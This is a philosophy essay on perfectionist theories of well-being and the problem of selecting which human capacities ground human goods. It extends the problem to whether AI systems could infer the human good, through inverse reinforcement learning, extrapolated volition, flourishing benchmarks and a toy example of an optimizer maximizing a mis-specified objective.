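Hurka has a defence that doesn't depend on the match. He holds that the perfectionist ideal, a life that fully develops human nature, is attractive in its own right. Hurka (2014), in *Five Questions about Normative Ethics*, describes his original plan as putting "old perfectionist wine in new bottles". On this view, he was refining an inherited ideal by looking for the concept of human nature that best captured its appeal. When he rejects a concept that includes occupying space, he can say that nobody drawn to the idea of a fully human life had that trait in mind. Von Kriegstein acknowledges that Hurka devoted the first part of his 1993 book to defending perfectionism directly.

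Dorsey tested this claim in *Three arguments for perfectionism* by asking how we would react to certain discoveries about ourselves. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a principle is attractive in its own right, people who find it attractive feel some pressure to accept what it implies, even when they don't like the implication.
2. Suppose we learned that a disposition to hypothermia belongs to the human essence.
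3. The Perfection Principle would then imply that exercising this disposition, by getting dangerously cold, is good for people.
4. We would feel no pressure to believe this, however convincing the discovery was.
5. So the Perfection Principle isn't attractive in its own right. It seemed attractive because we had been thinking of capacities like reason, whose exercise we already considered good.

The first step seems right. Someone drawn to hedonism will probably hesitate to deny that a man enjoying a cruel joke gets any good from it, because he does seem to be having a good time. She may decide that hedonism is false, but she gives something up in doing so, whereas there is nothing to give up in the case of hypothermia.

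The discovery isn't far-fetched either. A human body has to stay close to 37°C and can lose heat faster than it produces it. Every human being therefore has a disposition to hypothermia, and has it only because she is alive, so Hurka's rule seems to select it, as it did liability to disease. But Dorsey's argument doesn't require Hurka's rule to select it. A perfectionist can answer an ordinary counterexample by improving her rule. Dorsey asks her to imagine that she has finished improving it and it still selects the disposition to hypothermia.

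Mortality is a less clear-cut test, because some people do think a mortal life is better for us than an endless one. Williams argued that an immortal person would eventually get bored. But his argument would be just as good if mortality weren't essential to human beings, which supports Dorsey's suspicion that facts about essence don't influence our judgments about what is good for us.

### Bradford's reply

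Bradford answers that the perfectionist's general principle, that developing human nature is good for people, can survive the failure of a particular conception of human nature. There are many conceptions, such as the properties unique to humans or the properties essential to them. If one includes a worthless trait, a perfectionist can reject that conception and keep the principle. Bradford grants that if every possible conception failed, that would be good evidence against the principle.

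People often reason this way and are right to. Someone who believes that only the guilty should go to prison doesn't give up that belief when a court relies on a faulty lie detector. But her idea of guilt doesn't depend on the lie detector, so she can use it to find out that the machine is faulty. A perfectionist who rejects a conception of human nature because it includes hypothermia has no such check. She knows the conception is faulty only because she knows that hypothermia isn't good for anyone. Dorsey also asked her to suppose that the conception was correct, and if she replies that it can't be, she is reacting as he predicted.

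Bradford also argues that hypothermia is almost certainly not among the relevant features, because it leads to death and so conflicts with the others. This reply is more promising, since a perfectionist could turn it into a rule that doesn't mention value, excluding any trait whose exercise destroys the ability to exercise the rest. The rule would also exclude mortality. However, Bradford adds that we should expect the conflict to matter because the theory is about what makes for a good life, and a critic could fairly ask whether that remark brings value back in. The rule also doesn't exclude cruelty, which a person can practise for decades without losing any of her other capacities.

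Perfectionists have another way to dismiss both of Dorsey's examples. Bradford writes that the capacities perfectionists care about are capacities for activities, whereas hypothermia and death happen to people. A fairer test would therefore use something people do, and von Kriegstein provides one. Suppose we found out that discriminating against perceived outsiders is a central human capacity, which is at least possible, since anthropologists count ethnocentrism among the human universals. He asks whether we are more confident that such discrimination has no value in itself or that the Perfection Principle is true, and he suspects that few people would choose the principle.

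This test is less demanding than Dorsey's because it allows that we might feel some pressure, and perhaps some people would. But they probably find a hostile group appealing for its loyalty and shared effort, which they would have valued without the discovery.

### Can the principle and the judgments adjust to each other?

A perfectionist might say that nobody tests a principle in isolation, and appeal to reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and judgments to fit each other. Sobel considered this Kraut's best option.

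Von Kriegstein has no objection to the method for people who already have good reason to accept the Perfection Principle. Astronomers in the 1840s had excellent evidence for Newton's law of gravity, so when they saw Uranus straying from its predicted path, they kept the law and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Observers soon found Neptune. A perfectionist with equally good evidence for her principle could reasonably infer that human nature must contain whatever capacity would make the principle yield the right goods.

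But someone who is undecided about the principle has no particular reason to believe the theory, so if it gives a wrong result, the sensible response is to doubt it. The astronomers could also check their adjustment with a telescope, whereas perfectionists seldom check theirs against anything except the list of goods. Where there is outside evidence about human nature, as there is about ethnocentrism, it sometimes points to capacities that perfectionists don't want.

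Dorsey goes further and holds that our judgments about well-being would never give way to the Perfection Principle and an account of human nature, however good the account. If so, the adjustment is one-sided rather than mutual, and the account of human nature becomes, in von Kriegstein's words, "hostage to our judgments about well-being". But Dorsey's claim isn't true of everyone. Kraut was willing to deny that pleasure as such has value, and von Kriegstein thinks that perfectionists ought to accept that competent failure is as good as achievement. Convinced perfectionists sometimes revise their judgments, but usually where other people's intuitions were already divided.

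Reflective equilibrium supports perfectionism only as far as the Perfection Principle is plausible in its own right. A somewhat plausible principle gains some support if it organizes many of our judgments with few special adjustments. But perfectionists have needed adjustments for pleasure, pain, success and the worthless traits, which are most of what the principle had to get right. Von Kriegstein concludes that the indirect argument gives the theory no independent support, so defenders of the principle must argue for it directly. He adds that he hasn't refuted it, since there probably is a coherent version with a plausible list of goods.

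### Does the principle have any direct support?

Green and Brink's argument from the nature of agency is the most ambitious attempt to support the ideal, but a rational hedonist can resist it. Most other support comes from the ideal's intuitive appeal. Von Kriegstein finds the ideal somewhat plausible, and says that people are familiar with the idea of a "truly human life" and don't usually object to it until they hear counterexamples.

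Prinzing thinks this idea is common in ordinary thinking. For example, some deaf parents don't want their children to have treatment that would let them hear, and other people object for the children's sake. The parents can reply that their child will be happy in a close deaf community and will probably grow up wanting to stay in it. The objectors still think the child will miss important parts of a rich human life. Prinzing attributes their reaction to the thought that hearing is part of human nature and makes spoken language and music possible.

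The objectors may well be reasoning this way, but they could simply think that music is good. Perfectionism also may not support them. A child who grows up with a sign language exercises her capacity for language as fully as a hearing child does. Whether she is missing something depends partly on whether the central capacity is language or spoken language, and the Perfection Principle doesn't settle that.

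Prinzing discusses the old complaint that hedonism is a philosophy for pigs. Pigs can feel pleasure at least as well as we can, so a life of nothing but pleasure seems unsuited to a human being. Mill replied that people are capable of higher pleasures than pigs are. Prinzing thinks that both the complaint and the reply assume that the human good must fit human nature. We can test this assumption by imagining a pig that somehow came to understand and love Beethoven. If this seems good for the pig, although nothing in its nature calls for it, then perhaps we look down on a life of mere pleasure because music and friendship are better, rather than because pleasure alone falls short of human nature. A perfectionist can answer that the pig would have acquired a new nature, but she then needs an account of natures that explains why learning to love music changes a creature's nature.

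Prinzing also argues from other living things. Coastal redwoods flourish when they grow several hundred feet tall in a cool, foggy climate, and we work this out from what redwoods are like. He thinks it would be very strange to ignore human nature when we ask how people flourish. But a redwood doesn't want or feel anything, so its nature is all we have to go on. With people we can also ask what they enjoy and care about.

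Intuitions about human potential raise a more general difficulty. When a teacher tells a boy to live up to his potential, the advice sounds right because everyone understands it to mean his good potential, not his potential as a bully or a forger, even if that is considerable. The Perfection Principle can't draw support from this intuition, because the capacities it refers to have to be identified without using the word "good".

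### The deep problem

Bradford thinks that even if a perfectionist solved the selection problem, with a rule that chose all the right capacities for reasons unconnected with value, they would still have to explain why it is good to develop human capacities at all. She calls this the deep problem.

The rule would tell us what the goods have in common, and we could use it to test new candidates. But Bradford doubts that this is an explanation: "it unifies, but how does it explain goodness?" Suppose every novel on a prize shortlist has more than 300 pages and every rejected novel has fewer. Length might help us predict next year's shortlist, but it wouldn't be what makes the novels good.

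One answer appeals to a deeper kind of value. Nozick, for example, thought that value consists in organic unity, roughly the unity of diverse things in a whole. If developing our capacities makes our lives more unified, that would explain why it is good. Bradford points out that few philosophers accept Nozick's theory. She also thinks that this kind of answer abandons perfectionism, because unity would then ground our good, and its connection with human nature would be a coincidence.

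On a more Aristotelian view, it makes no sense to ask why developing our capacities is good, because to develop them is to flourish, and to flourish is to live well. Bradford replies that this shows only what it takes to be a good example of a human being. Like Dorsey, she notes that each of us belongs to many kinds, and asks why it should be good to be an example of the human kind.

Her own main answer is that every theory of well-being faces the same question about whatever it treats as basic, so the question is no more a problem for perfectionists than for anyone else.

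That seems true, but perfectionists had claimed to be better off than list theorists. Fletcher defends his list with almost the same reply, so a perfectionist who relies on it can no longer complain that a list stops explaining too soon. She can still say that she has one unexplained claim and he has six. But if she counted reason, sociability and the pursuit of pleasure as central because exercising each of them seemed good, she has made about as many unexplained choices as he has, and she also assumes the Perfection Principle.

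The question is also more pressing for some theories than for others. Few people would ask a hedonist why the way pain feels makes it bad, but it is natural to ask a perfectionist why it matters that ignorance leaves part of human nature undeveloped. Bradford herself takes the question seriously, warning that careful work on a view's structure may not be worth much if the view has no foundation.

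### Being and goodness

Shea and Kintz (2022), in *A Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, agree that Bradford's reply puts perfectionism level with its rivals, but they want an answer to the problem itself. They find one in Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who held that being and goodness are the same in reality. The two words differ in meaning but refer to one thing, much as "the morning star" and "the evening star" do. On his view, goodness is being considered as desirable.

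Their main example is a cheetah. A cub can't yet run at 70 miles an hour, while a grown cheetah can even when she is lying on the savanna. When she gets up and runs, her potential becomes actual, and she becomes more completely the kind of thing she is. For Aquinas, to be is to be actual, so she now has more being and, since being and goodness are the same, more goodness. In the same way, a person who develops and uses her human capacities has more being as a human, and her flourishing consists in that. On this view the deep problem disappears, because it makes no sense to ask why goodness is good.

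One objection is that things either exist or don't, so a running cheetah can't have more being than a sleeping one. Shea and Kintz answer that existing is all or nothing, but being actual in particular respects comes in degrees. Another objection is that disease and atrocities exist and aren't good. Following Aquinas, they reply that evil is the absence of something a thing ought to have, given its nature. Being unable to run is bad for a cheetah but not for a maple tree, and loneliness is bad for people because it is a lack of friendship.

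Hurka considered Aquinas's doctrine in 1993 and recommended discarding it. He couldn't see that it added guidance about how to live, or anything else beyond "rhetorical flourish". Shea and Kintz think it adds a foundation. They claim that if Aquinas's metaphysics is true, the deep problem has a solution, but they don't defend the metaphysics. They also argue that no perfectionist can avoid metaphysics, since human nature is itself a metaphysical idea.

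Even if we accept Shea and Kintz's metaphysics, it doesn't help us select the right traits. They deliberately leave open how to specify the characteristic human capacities, though they note that most perfectionists agree on physical, cognitive, volitional and social ones. But a torturer who perfects his technique also actualizes a potential. If that alone increases his being, it also increases his goodness. Shea and Kintz can answer that he lacks a rightly ordered will, which human nature requires. That answer relies on an account of human nature that already includes a rightly ordered will and excludes skill at torture, which is the account perfectionists have been looking for.

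Pain is also hard for them to explain. Loneliness may be only the lack of friendship, but a toothache doesn't seem to be the lack of anything. The tooth may lack health, but the pain is something extra, since a dentist can stop it with an injection before repairing the tooth.

It is also unclear why a fuller actuality should be desirable. Shea and Kintz take goodness to refer to what is "perfect or complete", but these words don't mean quite the same thing. A process can be complete without improving anything, as when a disease runs its full course. If "complete" means only that a thing has realized its potential, someone can accept that the cheetah is more complete and still ask why that is good. If "perfect" means excellent, the account already assumes goodness instead of explaining it.

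They try to say why the human kind is the one that matters. Following Kraut, they point out that we can't tell whether coffee is good for someone until we know whether that someone is a spouse or a dog, since caffeine is poisonous to dogs. This shows that what helps or harms a creature depends on how it is made. A hedonist can agree, because the poisoned dog suffers and dies and so loses its future pleasures, but she would deny that fulfilling the dog's nature is what is good for it.

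As direct support for the Perfection Principle, the argument will mostly persuade people who already accept Aquinas's view of being. For everyone else, it supports a somewhat plausible principle with a more doubtful one.

### Prinzing's two questions

Prinzing shares the wish for a deeper explanation, but he thinks perfectionists and their rivals have been answering different questions. Suppose a prestigious journal publishes a philosopher's paper, and this is good for him. We can ask why it is good for him, and the rival theories answer that he enjoyed it, that he wanted it, or that it was an achievement. A further question is why being enjoyable, wanted, or an achievement makes something good for a person. Prinzing thinks perfectionism is most plausible as an answer to this further question.

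Prinzing compares theories of well-being to answering "it's water" when someone asks why a liquid boils at 100°C. That answer explains something, but it would feel much less informative if nobody had any idea why water boils at that temperature. Prinzing proposes to go one step further than these theories by saying what people are.

| Why publishing the paper is good for him | What people are, according to a perfectionist who accepts this |
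|---|---|
| He enjoys it | Subjects of experience, who do well when they have good experiences |
| He wanted it | Desirers, who do well when they get what they desire |
| He pursued a goal and reached it | Active agents, who do well when they succeed in their goals |
| It is one of several objective goods | Several kinds of being at once, each with its own way of doing well |

Dorsey's *Prudential Perfectionism* treats flourishing itself as what is good for a person, whereas Prinzing's version of perfectionism can be combined with any theory of which things are good.

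Some philosophers hold that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience, and others find this baseless. Prinzing suggests that this long-running dispute arises because they disagree about what people are. If a person is only a subject of experience, a betrayal she never learns about isn't bad for her, but it might be if she is also an agent with projects and loyalties. Prinzing hopes that we can make progress by getting an independent understanding of what people are and then seeing which theory of well-being fits it, though he admits that what people are is contentious too.

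The proposal also avoids Fletcher's objection about newborns, who lack the aim that Bradford's account of pain requires. On Prinzing's version, a perfectionist can say that pain is bad because it hurts, and that hurting matters because people, including newborns, are subjects of experience.

The selection problem gets smaller as a result. Nobody has to explain why making fire isn't a central capacity, because no competing theory treats people as essentially makers of fire. The remaining choice is among a few broad descriptions of people, such as experiencer, agent, valuer and organism.

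But we are still choosing, and the explanation takes the same form whatever we choose. Burglars do well as burglars when they steal without getting caught. Prinzing can say that being a burglar isn't what anyone is at bottom, but that reply depends on what "at bottom" means. We could try to define the phrase without appealing to well-being. Philosophers who study personal identity, for instance, ask whether you would go with your brain if surgeons transplanted it into another body, and some conclude that each of us is fundamentally a living animal.

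Dorsey's test applies here too. If those philosophers turned out to be right, a perfectionist of Prinzing's kind would have to conclude that our good is the good of an organism, which presumably means health, survival and reproduction. Hardly anyone would stop believing that joy and friendship are good for people in themselves. We would more likely decide that what we fundamentally are, in the sense that matters for identity, isn't what matters for well-being. We would then be using our judgments about well-being to choose the description, as we used them to choose the capacities before.

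Prinzing thinks that health is good for us because we are biological organisms, happiness because we are emotional beings, succeeding in our goals because we are rational agents, and close relationships because we are social beings. But we are also competitive and vengeful beings, and he would need a reason for leaving those out. So anyone who accepts several goods still faces the selection problem, but must now choose among the kinds of being we are instead of among our traits.

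A hedonist has an easier task because she needs only one description of human nature. She can say that pain is bad for a newborn because the baby is a subject of experience, and this explanation may be true. Fletcher would still think it unnecessary, since he argues that in the case of pain perfectionists offer "one level of explanation too many". We are also much more certain that the pain is bad for the baby than that the baby is fundamentally a subject of experience, so if we accept this description, it will be largely because of what we already believe about the baby's pain.

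## Could a machine work out the human good from facts about human nature?

Philosophers may rely on their beliefs about what is good only because they know too little about human beings. Suppose an AI system knew all the biology, psychology and history of our species, and someone asked it to work out from these facts what is good for people.

A machine with enough knowledge of human nature could establish whether lethal violence is an adaptation, which Fuentes doubts, and which concepts best explain human behaviour, which Hurka wanted to know. But it would still have to decide whether being an adaptation, or explaining a lot of behaviour, makes a trait a basis of human goods. Choosing traits by uniqueness, by essence or by near-universal goals would still pick out different capacities, even if the machine made no factual mistakes in applying each rule.

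Scientists also often have several theories that fit the data, and they look for a new observation that would fit some of the theories but not others. Rival rules for selecting traits all fit the same observations. If pleasure is a central capacity under one rule but not another, people will seek it just as much whichever rule is right. The system could choose between the rules by treating people's judgments about good lives as evidence of what is good for them. That would be sensible, but it assumes something about value that doesn't follow from the biology, psychology or history.

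*Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human values), describes two ways an AI might arrive at our morality unaided. If moral values are objective, an AI could discover them as it could discover a mathematical proof. Alternatively, it could make the values that evolved in humans part of its own view of the world.

A perfectionist could use the comparison with mathematics if the Perfection Principle were an objective truth that any reasoner could discover. The system could then combine it with the facts about human beings. But mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, and there is no equally accepted test for a rule that selects traits. The paper also supposes that objective values are independent of the details of human nature, in which case we can't use them to determine which of those details matter.

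Deriving values from evolution has the same problem as the simple rule based on natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces human values to natural selection, but it also traces selfishness and the struggle for wealth and power to the same source. The system would need some other reason to keep parental care and reject the love of dominance.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

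Computer scientists have a precise version of this problem for preferences. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and infers a "reward function", which scores each action in each situation by how well it serves what the person wants. Programmers usually assume that the person pursues her goals perfectly, or with random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a program could infer without that assumption.

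Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns a reward function into actions. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce exactly what she does. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the program already knows what she would do in every situation. They then prove that every possible reward function fits, since each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

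Suppose Ruth phones her sister on Sundays, when she is rested, and watches television on weekday evenings, when she is tired. Here are five explanations.

| What Ruth wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To talk to her sister | She does what she wants when rested, but watches television out of habit when tired |
| Not to talk to her sister | She does the opposite of what she wants when rested, but watches television out of habit when tired |
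| Television on weekdays and her sister on Sundays | She always does what she wants |
| Her sister on weekdays and television on Sundays | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing | She follows this routine regardless |

All five explanations predict the same behavior that week, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to help her. A helper who thought she missed her sister might suggest a short call on Wednesday, while one who thought she dreaded the calls might help her get out of them.

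Most people would choose the explanation on which Ruth wants to talk to her sister, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the others are not much more complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanations on which Ruth is perfectly rational, perfectly perverse or without any goal contain little beyond that information, so they are about as simple as possible. The explanation on which she doesn't want to talk to her sister reverses both parts of the sensible one, which adds very little to the program.

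This result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest description. It holds for languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a score, in a few steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are more complex than the silly ones, because a sensible explanation has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include how strong the bias was for each good.

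The program could ask Ruth what she wants, but her answer is more behaviour, which equally odd explanations could also fit. If she wants the opposite of whatever she pursues, she may also say the opposite of what she thinks. Yet people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people couldn't have got these assumptions from observation alone. They compare their result with David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. They hope that a few such assumptions plus a lot of data would be enough to infer what people want.

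Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result for behaviour and reward functions, so extending it to human goods is only an analogy, though a close one. Human traits correspond to Ruth's behaviour, and human goods correspond to her goals. The planner corresponds to an account of which traits belong to human nature working properly and which are malfunctions. For example, a bias against outsiders might be healthy loyalty or, as Groll and Lott think, a failure of judgment. Simplicity doesn't help either, because the simplest rules are that every human trait is central and that none is. Even the claim that developing human capacities is *bad* for people is consistent with all the facts about how people live.

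Human goods are harder to identify than Ruth's desires in one way. A system with complete knowledge could examine Ruth's brain as well as her behaviour. If it found a process that represented a conversation with her sister and made plans to bring one about, it would have a good reason to think Ruth wants to talk to her sister. But if it looked inside people for the basis of human goods, it would find the capacity for cruelty as well as the capacity for friendship.

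### Extrapolating traits and extrapolating judgments

A machine could get the missing assumptions from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a very powerful AI should start by doing what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Where these improved wishes diverged, the AI would leave people's options open. He meant this as a starting point from which humanity could choose something better, so it isn't a theory of well-being. But philosophers could use the same method to find out what is good for people.

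In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred kill Steve wouldn't give Fred what he wants, in the sense that matters.

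Fred's hatred and his disapproval of hatred are both part of his psychology. A machine that extrapolated his traits would model him with all of them fully developed, and that Fred might be better at both friendship and hatred. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating Fred's judgments about his traits instead. He uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they, being human, wish they were. A programmer who chose to extrapolate compassion but not hatred would be relying on their own judgment about which trait to leave out. Yudkowsky thinks the machine should extrapolate people's ability to make such judgments, so that the choice doesn't depend on one programmer.

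An ambitious perfectionist can't accept this as an account of what makes things good. She has to start from human traits, so she needs a rule that excludes Fred's hatred. If she uses Fred's improved judgments to exclude it, then things are good for him because he would want them under better conditions, and she now holds a desire theory. That theory also implies that a life of counting grass is good for the mathematician on Harvard's lawns, unless growing up further with other people would change her mind.

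Yudkowsky points out that a machine that extrapolated each baby's wishes separately might turn babies into "super-infants" instead of adults. The expectation that a baby will grow up comes from her genes and her parents, and at six months it isn't in her mind. He avoids the problem by extrapolating everyone's wishes together, so that adults have a say in how babies develop. Perfectionism allows a more direct answer. Kraut can say that growing up is good for the baby because of the kind of creature she is.

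Perfectionists could still use extrapolated judgments as evidence. If people who knew more and had thought longer all agreed that friendship was central to a good life and ethnocentrism wasn't, that would be a good reason to look for an account of human nature that includes one and excludes the other. Green's followers could go further, since they consider the capacity to assess one's desires the core of human nature. Extrapolating Fred's judgments would then be a way of developing his most important trait. But someone has to choose that trait over the others, and Green's argument for choosing it didn't convince the rational hedonist.

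The evidence is only as good as the method of improvement. A machine can't find out what wisdom is by asking what Fred would say if he were wiser, because it would already need to know what counts as wiser. Yudkowsky proposes asking how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then using that definition in the next round. He admits that different starting definitions may lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard, but doesn't much mind so long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live". He also admits that the extrapolated majority might be selfish. Different endpoints are a bigger problem for a perfectionist, since they would support different accounts of human nature.

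Critics doubt that people would agree even under ideal conditions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal implies that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. This is slightly unfair, since his plan allows for wishes that never converge. But the plan gives the machine no answer in those cases, which are most likely to involve traits that people already dispute, such as loyalty to one's own group.

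### Learning from what people have written

An optimist can reply that real people have already written down an enormous number of judgments about human life, so nobody needs to extrapolate an imaginary humanity. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in billions of texts. Heylighen argues that people couldn't program their values into a machine explicitly, because they are unaware of most of them, but that language models absorb many of these values from the texts. He calls what they absorb "acquired preferences", as opposed to the "inherent values" that evolution gives to living things. He therefore thinks models can learn what people value without inheriting the drive for dominance. Whether AI systems could acquire such a drive in other ways is disputed.

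If the optimist is right, a language model doesn't have to derive the right traits from biology. After training on millions of novels, obituaries and letters of advice, it will associate friendship with a good life and cruelty with a bad one, and will agree with most readers that someone who never learns to make fire isn't missing much. It can then select traits by reflective equilibrium, as perfectionists do. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends aligning language models by this method, which seeks coherence among moral judgments, moral principles and background theories. An account of human nature could be one of those theories.

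A machine might do this better than philosophers. Von Kriegstein complained that a fine-tuned theory can't fail to match our judgments. A machine could answer part of his complaint by fitting a rule to half of a large collection of judgments and testing it on the other half. If a short rule that didn't mention value correctly predicted the second half, that would be strong evidence that human goods have something in common. We would still have to ask whether the common feature makes the goods good, which is Bradford's deep problem.

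However, the system would be copying human judgments, including their faults. People have written in praise of conquest and revenge as well as against them. A model that had learned only from the psychiatry textbooks of 1960 would have classified homosexuality as a disorder, and could have built a coherent account of healthy development around that mistake. Some of our present judgments are probably as bad, and we don't know which. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate moral growth partly because he expects later generations to be horrified by practices that seem normal now.

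Where people disagree, the texts don't determine what the model should do, so someone has to decide. Fletcher, for example, leaves knowledge off his list, while most list theorists include it. A model could report both views, adopt the more popular one or pick the one with the better arguments. The model's agreement with us would also be weak evidence that we are right. If it concluded that friendship is central to human nature, it would have learned this largely from people who already thought so.

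### How recent proposals choose their goods

Several groups have recently proposed to make AI systems promote human flourishing. They too have to decide what flourishing includes.

The most explicit list is in the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of language models. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, put 1,229 questions to 28 models and scored the answers on seven dimensions. The best models scored 72 out of 100. Five of the dimensions come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. He chose them because nearly everyone wants them, and wants them for their own sake.

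These criteria resemble Sher's near-universal goals. Like his rule, they may let in high status, so something else must be keeping it off the list. The other two dimensions don't meet the criteria in the same way. Financial stability is included because it helps people keep the other goods. The team added faith and spirituality partly because the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active faith tend to flourish more in other respects. That would make faith a means to flourishing, and VanderWeele treated religious community as a pathway to it. The team's other reason is that many people consider spiritual life essential to flourishing.

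The choice of dimensions affects the results because the benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score on any one of them. A model that scores 90 on six dimensions and 30 on faith would get about 77 overall, or 90 if faith were left out.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, decline to list human goods. They describe hedonism, desire theories, objective list theories and perfectionism, and recommend drawing on all four. They would let users and communities decide which goals an AI system should help them pursue. Unlike Yudkowsky, they don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint.

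This leaves the selection problem to users, which is politically attractive because few people want a company to choose their goods for them. But the problem remains. Laukkonen and colleagues also reject the view that AI systems should satisfy preferences "regardless of whether they are appropriate or not", which raises Dorsey's open question of what it is appropriate to value. They want developers to filter training texts to favour "genuine moral depth" over mere politeness, and whoever designs that filter has to judge what moral depth is before any user has chosen anything.

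Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, also avoid imposing one vision of flourishing, but they are more open about what this requires. Economists often exclude preferences that result from addiction or ignorance. Edelman and colleagues point out that deciding what to exclude takes judgments about flourishing that the preferences don't contain. Even asking people about their values raises what they too call a "selection problem". A researcher could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons, and to learn whether that person values integrity, the researcher has to know that a choice between truth and kindness is relevant.

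They propose "thick models of value", which would limit what can count as a value much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence. The models would include love and responsibility but exclude passing fads and addictions. People could still choose which of the permitted values to hold. Such a model might show whether the mathematician really values counting grass or only does it compulsively. If she values it on reflection, the model doesn't imply that she is wrong.

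The Catholic Church's proposal is the closest to traditional perfectionism. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, starts from the view that human beings are rational, have bodies, exist in relationships and desire truth by nature. It judges any use of AI by whether that use supports human dignity and "the fullness of the human vocation". Pope Leo XIV followed the note with an encyclical on AI in May 2026. He wrote that people find fulfilment in sincerely giving themselves to others, according to the American bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

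The Vatican's account has answers to problems that troubled secular perfectionists. On this account, newborns and unconscious people keep their worth even though they can't reason, because human dignity comes from being made in the image of God, not from using any ability. Cruelty isn't a basis of human goods, even though people are capable of it, because God gave people their abilities for a higher purpose. This vocation determines which traits ground human goods, so no one has to adjust a neutral description of human nature to select them. But a machine that knew only human biology, psychology and history couldn't work out that people have this vocation. It would know that billions of people have believed they do, but it would need some further reason to think they were right.

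## What would happen if an optimizer maximized an imperfect account of human nature?

An account of human nature written for a machine will probably omit some real goods and include a few mistakes. People who hold a mistaken theory of the good life can ignore its strangest implications, but an optimizer, meaning a system that searches for whatever scores highest on a stated objective and brings it about, would act on them. Hurka's 1993 theory is a good test case because he states its aim as a quantity that everyone should maximize.

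### How Hurka adds up perfection

Hurka wants everyone to promote the greatest development of all human beings, a quantity he calls "global value" in a passage that Haji quotes. Calculated life by life, global value depends on the "lifetime value" of each person's life, which depends on how far she develops at each time. People should give others' development the same weight as their own, so a pianist should practice less if teaching would produce more development overall.

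Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, contrasts a well-rounded life, which achieves all the goods, with a life that concentrates on one good and takes it as far as possible. In 1993 he favoured balance, arguing that the worth of some extra knowledge compared with some extra achievement depends on how much of each a person already has. A little physics therefore adds more to the life of a successful builder who knows nothing than to the life of a physicist. He answered the objection that this recommends dabbling by saying that the best life available to most people is still moderately specialized, since people who spread themselves too thinly don't get far in anything.

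Hurka rejects the simplest way to combine the value of lives, which is to add it up, because it implies that a large enough population of people with barely any knowledge or achievement would be better than a smaller population of people who flourish. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that perfectionism alone can't avoid it, because a life can contain some of the best things and still be barely worth living if it also contains enough suffering.

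Averaging also implies that the world gets worse whenever someone is born whose life is slightly below the average, and some versions even imply that we should kill the people below it. Hurka's compromise lets each additional life add value, but less as the number of lives grows.

None of this settles how to divide resources among people who already exist. Nietzsche held that the value of a society lies mainly in its few most excellent members. A milder view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts everyone but gives more weight to gains by people who have already achieved greater perfection. If the value of a life were the square of its perfection, raising someone from 9 to 10 would add 19, while raising someone from 99 to 100 would add 199. On this view, a school with one place left should give it to the person at 99.

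Even if the gifted get no extra weight, they will attract resources if they develop more from the same teaching. Other considerations favour equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Spinoza's view that one person's understanding doesn't get in the way of another's, and Hurka thinks perfectionism tends to favour material equality.

### Dividing a hundred units

Suppose the designers of an optimizer give it a list of four central capacities: knowledge, achievement, physical skill and the capacity to dominate other people. They included the last by mistake, perhaps because they used Hurka's explanatory method and found that competition for status explains much of human behaviour. They also forgot passive enjoyment, such as Bertie Wooster's afternoon at his club. The optimizer has 100 units of one person's time and energy to divide among the four capacities. Each unit yields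 1 unit of perfection if it goes to knowledge, achievement or physical skill, and 1.1 if it goes to domination.

The table gives the division that scores highest under three ways of combining the four amounts.

| Rule | Knowledge | Achievement | Physical skill | Domination | Passive enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the amounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Add their square roots | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 0 |
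| Multiply the amounts | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

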